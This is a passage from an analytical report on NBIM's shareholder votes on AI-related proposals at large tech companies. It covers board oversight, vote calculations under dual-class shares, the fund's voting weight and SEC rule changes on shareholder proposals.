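On the same ballot, NBIM opposed the proposal for a report on external data used to develop Meta's AI because it saw no significant gap. NBIM did not explain why it treated the two proposals on AI and data differently. Users often tell chatbots private things directly, and NBIM may think that Meta reports less about this than about its training data.

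### Board oversight

NBIM's votes are known on two proposals to strengthen board oversight of AI. It opposed both, despite its emphasis on holding boards accountable for AI.

Amazon shareholders voted on an early proposal of this kind in May 2024. Its filers wanted a new committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI, with the power to meet employees and customers and hire outside experts, according to the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Human Rights Impact on AI Deployment* (2024). Shareholders rejected it and 13 other proposals, Bensinger reported in *Amazon.com investors reject all 14 outside proposals at meeting*. No record of NBIM's vote on it was found.

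In a 2025 proposal, shareholders asked Amazon for an independent assessment of how well its board and existing committees were set up to oversee the human rights risks of AI, according to PRI's *Assessment of board structure for oversight of AI at AMAZON.COM, INC*. They did not ask for a new committee. NBIM voted against the proposal.

In June 2026 NBIM also opposed a proposal to add oversight of AI risks to the duties listed in the charter of Alphabet's audit committee. A similar proposal, drafted by Trillium Asset Management for 2024, would have made the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the company's AI principles.

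The obvious defence of these votes is that such proposals are too prescriptive. NBIM wants boards to oversee AI, but its 2023 view does not specify which committee should do so, and NBIM says it seeks to avoid micromanaging companies. A board might reasonably give the job to the audit committee, another committee or all the directors. This argument is fairly strong against the Alphabet proposal and would be stronger against the new committee proposed at Amazon.

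This argument is weaker against Amazon's 2025 proposal, because an outside assessment would have left the board free to decide what to change. NBIM had no general objection to outside assessments, since it supported the warehouse audit on the same ballot. It also does not always let boards decide their own structure. On that ballot it voted for a mandatory policy of separating the roles of chief executive and chair, on which it has a firm published position.

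NBIM gave the no-gap rationale for both votes and did not say that either proposal was too prescriptive. Its private talks with boards may have given it good grounds for that rationale, but it has not published any.

The no-gap rationale is particularly hard to accept at Alphabet. On the same ballot, NBIM found the company's disclosure inadequate on both AI misinformation and customer data risks. Its disclosure rationale starts from the principle that the board should account for material risks, so by NBIM's own standard the board had fallen short on two AI-related subjects. These gaps are a reason to examine the board's oversight more closely, although a board can oversee a risk well and still report on it badly, and changing its charter would not necessarily improve its reports. NBIM supported the re-election of all ten directors, and its votes for the two reports were its only pressure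 on Alphabet's board over AI at that meeting.

### The votes on human rights, privacy and oversight

NBIM's votes come from its meeting pages, except for the vote on Palantir's impact assessment, which comes from ThePrint.

| Meeting | Request | Fund's vote | Rationale | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers' use and human rights** | | | | |
| Amazon, May 2023 | Study of Rekognition | For | Disclosure | Not found |
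| Amazon, May 2023 | Customer due diligence | Against | None given | Not found |
| Microsoft, Dec 2023 | High-risk countries | For | Disclosure | Not found |
| Microsoft, Dec 2023 | Weapons development | Against | None given | Not found |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | High-risk countries | For | Disclosure | Not found |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Weapons development | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | High-risk countries | For | Disclosure | 27.5% |
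| Microsoft, Dec 2025 | Human rights due diligence | Against | No-gap | 26.3% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Human rights due diligence | For | Disclosure | Not found |
| Palantir, June 2026 | Third-party assessment of human rights due diligence | For | Disclosure | Not found |
| Palantir, June 2026 | Human rights impact assessment | For | Disclosure | Not found |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Customer data and government use | For | Disclosure | Not found |
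| Microsoft, Dec 2026 | Human rights due diligence | Not found | Not found | Meeting on 8 Dec |
| **Advertising and chatbots** | | | | |
| Alphabet, 2023 to 2025 | Human rights impact of AI-driven advertising | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | For | Disclosure | Not found |
| **Board oversight** | | | | |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | Not found | Not found | Not found |
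| Amazon, May 2025 | Assessment of board oversight of AI | Against | No-gap | Not found |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI in the audit committee's charter | Against | No-gap | Not found |

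## What the results mean and how much the fund's vote counted

The highest known total support for any of the AI proposals was 43 percent, at Netflix in June 2024. The misinformation proposals at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet received much less, between 17 and 21 percent. The results at Meta and Alphabet are not directly comparable with Microsoft's because both companies have dual-class shares, with the founders' shares carrying ten votes each.

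### Founder control and independent support

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns ten of them, with ten votes each, and other investors own 90, with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but has 100 of the 190 votes. If the holders of 54 ordinary shares support a proposal and everyone else opposes it, independent support is 60 percent (54 of 90) but total support is only 28 percent (54 of 190). Even if every investor except the founder voted in favour, the proposal would get only 47 percent. A fund with one ordinary share would own 1 percent of the company and have about half a percent of the votes.

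Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts independent support for the misinformation proposals at 56.3 percent at Meta and 45.7 percent at Alphabet. Open MIC, an advocacy group, left out the founders' super-voting shares and the votes of a small group of corporate insiders. It had filed both proposals, with Arjuna Capital and the campaign group Ekō as co-filers, so it had an interest in a high figure, and its press release doesn't show the calculation. Makinde and Lee's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* gives a smaller majority at Meta, 53.6 percent, perhaps because someone swapped two digits.

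One can roughly check Open MIC's figures for independent support by assuming that all the insiders voted against. Total support then equals independent support multiplied by the outsiders' share of the votes cast. At Alphabet, total support was 17.6 percent and independent support was 45.7 percent, so outsiders would have cast about 39 percent of the votes and insiders about 61 percent. At Meta, the insiders' share comes to about 70 percent. These shares are plausible for companies that founders control, but one would need the insiders' actual holdings to confirm Open MIC's figures.

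Independent support differs from the result under equal voting rights, because the founders would still own shares and could still vote. In the example above, the proposal would get 54 percent with one vote per share, not 60. At Alphabet, the misinformation proposal would have failed even with equal voting rights unless some insiders had supported it.

Independent support is still the better measure for comparing companies. Microsoft has a single class of shares and no controlling founder, so total support for a proposal there should be close to independent support. By that measure, outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet gave the misinformation proposals more than twice as much support as Microsoft's shareholders gave nearly the same request. Some Meta and Alphabet shareholders may have been protesting against the founders' control. At the same two meetings, proposals for one vote per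 share received 84 and 81 percent of the independent vote, according to Open MIC.

Campaigners sometimes mix figures for the total vote and the independent vote. Makinde and Lee, who work for the Canadian shareholder group SHARE, list Microsoft's 21 percent of the total vote beside Alphabet's 45.7 percent of the independent vote. They do give both figures for SHARE's own 2025 proposal on Alphabet's AI-driven advertising, which received 14.3 percent of the total vote and 37.7 percent of the independent vote. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) counts 18 AI proposals that went to a vote in the 2025 season, of which eight won more than 20 percent of the independent vote and five won more than 30 percent. Total support would be lower wherever insiders opposed the proposals.

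### The fund's direct weight at Microsoft

Microsoft's December 2025 meeting allows a fairly good estimate of how much the fund's own shares counted. The proposal for a report on high-risk countries, which NBIM supported, received 1,406,735,187 votes for and 3,712,753,371 against, according to Microsoft (2025). Support was therefore 27.48 percent of about 5.12 billion votes. This total excludes abstentions and the 1.14 billion shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions.

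Fouche and Adomaitis reported that the fund owned 1.35 percent of Microsoft on 30 June 2025, a stake worth $50 billion. That puts the whole company's value at about $3.7 trillion. At roughly $500 a share, Microsoft had about 7.4 billion shares, and the fund owned about 100 million of them. If NBIM voted all its shares, it cast 1.95 percent of the votes on this proposal. This is higher than its 1.35 percent stake because many other shareholders did not vote.

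This estimate assumes that the fund's stake did not change between June and the date that determined who could vote, that NBIM voted as it had announced, and that it had lent out none of the shares. The estimate that Microsoft had 7.4 billion shares matters less, because the meeting results account for 6.32 billion, and even if Microsoft had only that many, the fund's weight would be 1.67 percent. Lending could make a bigger difference, reducing the fund's weight to about 1.5 percent if a quarter of its shares were out on loan.

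The table shows how the two human rights proposals would have fared if NBIM had voted differently with 100 million shares.

| NBIM's vote | High-risk countries | Human rights due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| As announced (for the first, against the second) | 27.5% | 26.3% |
| The opposite of what it announced | 25.5% | 28.3% |
| No vote | 26.0% | 26.9% |

NBIM could therefore affect which of the two proposals won more support, but not whether either passed. For the high-risk countries proposal to win a majority, holders of another 1.15 billion shares, between 11 and 12 times the fund's holding, would have had to switch sides, and the result would still have been advisory.

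The fund accounted for a larger share of the votes on its side when few other shareholders agreed with it. Fouche and Adomaitis reported that NBIM would also oppose Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as chair of the board, along with his pay package. Nadella was re-elected to the board with 93.5 percent of the vote. On the same assumptions, the fund cast about 30 percent of the votes against him.

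### Whether early announcements sway other shareholders

NBIM's influence could be larger than its stake if other shareholders follow its announcements. Smith Ihenacho writes in NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025* that transparency extends NBIM's impact beyond its ownership stake, and that when it publishes or explains its votes, "others take notice". She offers no data on whether they vote differently as a result.

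However, NBIM says in the disclaimer to its 2025 voting review that the publication "is not intended to influence the vote of other shareholders". The two statements are compatible, since an announcement can have effects that its publisher did not intend. The disclaimer probably also has a legal purpose, because NBIM says in the same passage that it will not apply its policies where doing so would count as trying to influence control of a company with US-registered securities.

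Journalists notice the fund's votes. Reuters reported NBIM's Microsoft votes on the day of the announcement, and it mentioned the fund in the headline of another story, *Nike shareholders reject climate proposal backed by Norway wealth fund* (Kaye, 2026). That proposal asked Nike how it planned to meet its emissions targets. The coverage doesn't show that any investor changed its vote.

The timing limits how much NBIM's announcement could have influenced other shareholders. Microsoft's proxy statement was dated 21 October 2025, and NBIM announced its votes on 30 November, five days before the meeting. Shareholders can usually change their votes until the meeting, but many had probably voted or made up their minds before NBIM's announcement.

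The two human rights proposals provide a crude test of whether many investors copied NBIM. If they had, one would expect the proposal it backed to have received more support than the one it opposed. Excluding the fund's own shares, the proposal it opposed received slightly more. But the proposals were different, and the support of the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services for the due diligence report may have outweighed any influence NBIM had.

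A year earlier, the training-data proposal that NBIM opposed had received almost twice as much support as the misinformation proposal that it backed. PRI lists five other investors that declared their support for the training-data proposal, including the Italian asset manager Anima, which thought more disclosure would help investors assess how Microsoft managed the risk. An undecided shareholder looking for guidance would have found investors on both sides.

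These cases suggest that NBIM does not sway a large share of other investors' votes, but they can't rule out an effect of a few percentage points. Proposals that NBIM supports could do better on average even if it had no influence, because it tries to pick well-founded proposals, which other investors would probably support anyway. A convincing study would compare similar proposals before and after NBIM began announcing its votes in 2021, and separate its influence from that of the proxy advisers.

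### What companies did

Some companies changed their reporting or policies around the time of these proposals, but the changes are hard to attribute to the votes. For example, Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report between the 2023 and 2024 votes on misinformation. Support in the first vote was low, and Microsoft had other reasons to publish, including pressure from governments and customers.

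Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), filed on 5 November 2025, describes a new Trusted Technology Review portal and stronger steps in the company's human rights due diligence. Shareholders voted on due diligence a month later, so the result cannot have caused these changes. Microsoft may have wanted to win over shareholders before the meeting, or may have been responding to the *Guardian*'s reporting on the Israeli military.

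Proposals can also achieve something without a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO withdrew its requests for AI transparency reports at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both companies, according to Makinde and Lee. This is probably why there is no record of an NBIM vote at Disney. Such agreements are arguably better for the filer than a 40 percent vote that the board ignores, but NBIM's vote plays no direct part in them. The prospect of support from large investors may still strengthen a filer's position in negotiations.

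NBIM has tried to measure the influence of its private meetings, but not of its votes. It reported that 17 percent of the companies it had talked to about net-zero targets later set science-based ones, a higher rate than in its comparison groups. NBIM acknowledges that many factors affect such decisions. The study covered climate, so it provides little evidence about NBIM's influence on AI issues.

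### Falling support

Support for Microsoft's training-data proposal fell from 36.2 percent in 2024 to 13.4 percent in 2025. NBIM voted against it both times, so the fund did not cause the fall. The drop of almost 23 percentage points corresponds to more than 1.1 billion votes, over 11 times the fund's holding. Either several very large investors or many smaller ones must have changed their votes.

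The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative advocacy group, submitted both versions of the proposal, as it explains in *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024) and *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025). The wording of the request was practically the same. Investors may have thought Microsoft's reporting had improved, or may have become more reluctant to support any proposal of this kind.

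Other AI proposals kept most of their support when they returned. At Microsoft, the misinformation proposal and the oil and gas proposal each lost only one or two percentage points. At Meta, support for the training-data proposal rose slightly between 2025 and 2026.

NBIM's own support for sustainability proposals of all kinds fell from 34 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025. The number it supported fell from 160 to 73, IPE reported. The total number of proposals also fell, from 472 to 316. If NBIM had supported 34 percent of the 2025 proposals, it would have voted for about 107. The drop in proposals therefore explains roughly 53 of the 87 fewer votes in favour, and NBIM's lower rate of support explains the other 34.

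NBIM attributed the lower rate to "a decline in the quality of the underlying proposals", many of which it considered misdirected or immaterial. It also said some companies faced conflicting proposals. Five filers submitted more than a third of the proposals in the first half of 2025. Microsoft's December ballot partly fits this account, since two of its six shareholder proposals concerned censorship and each received less than 1 percent support. If NBIM counts such requests as sustainability proposals, they would lower its rate of support without any change in its standards.

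Campaigners put more of the blame for falling support on investors' circumstances. Majority Action, which has filed AI proposals itself, argues that US investors face narrower interpretations of their duty to clients and closer scrutiny from regulators and legislators. It is responding to the general claim that proposals got worse, not criticising NBIM, which it ranks among the leading investors on AI. The training-data vote supports its argument, because support for nearly the same request fell by almost two thirds in a year.

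NBIM's support for AI-related proposals also varied sharply from year to year. Among those on which its votes are known, including the human rights proposals at Microsoft, it supported seven of 11 in 2024, one of nine in 2025 and six of 13 in 2026. Changes in the proposals' topics explain much of the variation. The known 2025 votes include three on training data proposals, which NBIM has always opposed, and none on misinformation proposals, which it has always supported.

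### Getting onto the ballot

NBIM can vote only on proposals that reach the ballot, and US companies can now exclude them more easily than Apple could before its 2024 meeting. In 2025 SEC staff replaced their guidance with a version that made exclusion easier, according to the voting-research firm Manifest (2025). NBIM saw the smaller number of proposals in the first half of that year as a sign that filers had withdrawn more or companies had excluded more.

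That autumn, Microsoft excluded a proposal from the frequent filer John Chevedden without the staff's agreement. It had asked for a letter in August, arguing that Chevedden had missed the deadline, but a government shutdown prevented the staff from answering. The law firm BCLP called the decision unusual but not unprecedented. Chevedden responded by urging shareholders to vote against the chair of the board's governance committee.

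For the 2026 season, SEC staff stepped back from reviewing companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, and they made that decision permanent in August. In January 2026, Amazon told the filers of a proposal on workers' freedom of association that it would leave the proposal off its May ballot, according to one co-filer's *Responsible Investments Report 2025* (2026). The filers had already changed the text to try to meet the SEC's new guidance.

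SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that none of the "dire predictions" about the season had come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*. AI proposals did reach the ballots at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Palantir that year, which partly supports his claim, but the ballots don't show which proposals the companies left out.

The SEC's plan to abolish Rule 14a-8 would remove the federal right to have shareholder proposals included in proxy materials. SEC (2026) argues that many of the original reasons for the rule have not held up in practice, and that it may have discouraged states from writing their own laws. Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" as Delaware, Texas and other states decide what will replace it, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. At the start of December, McRitchie was still urging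 Congress to oppose the plan.

Two less prominent changes would also weaken filers. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would let a company decide more often how to vote the proxies it had collected when a shareholder raised a proposal at the meeting that was not in the proxy materials. Shareholders could opt out for their own shares. The SEC also wants to end notices of exempt solicitation, which are public filings that shareholders use to argue their case before a vote. Chevedden used one against Microsoft in 2025, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice used one for the due diligence proposal in 2026.

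Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The promise came from a settlement with NLPC, the group behind the training-data proposals. NLPC had filed a proposal asking Microsoft to preserve access to the ballot, and similar ones at Procter & Gamble and Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft usually meets in December, so its promise should cover the 2027 meeting. The promise does not bind Amazon, Meta or Alphabet, whose meetings in May and June 2027 could be their first without the federal rule.
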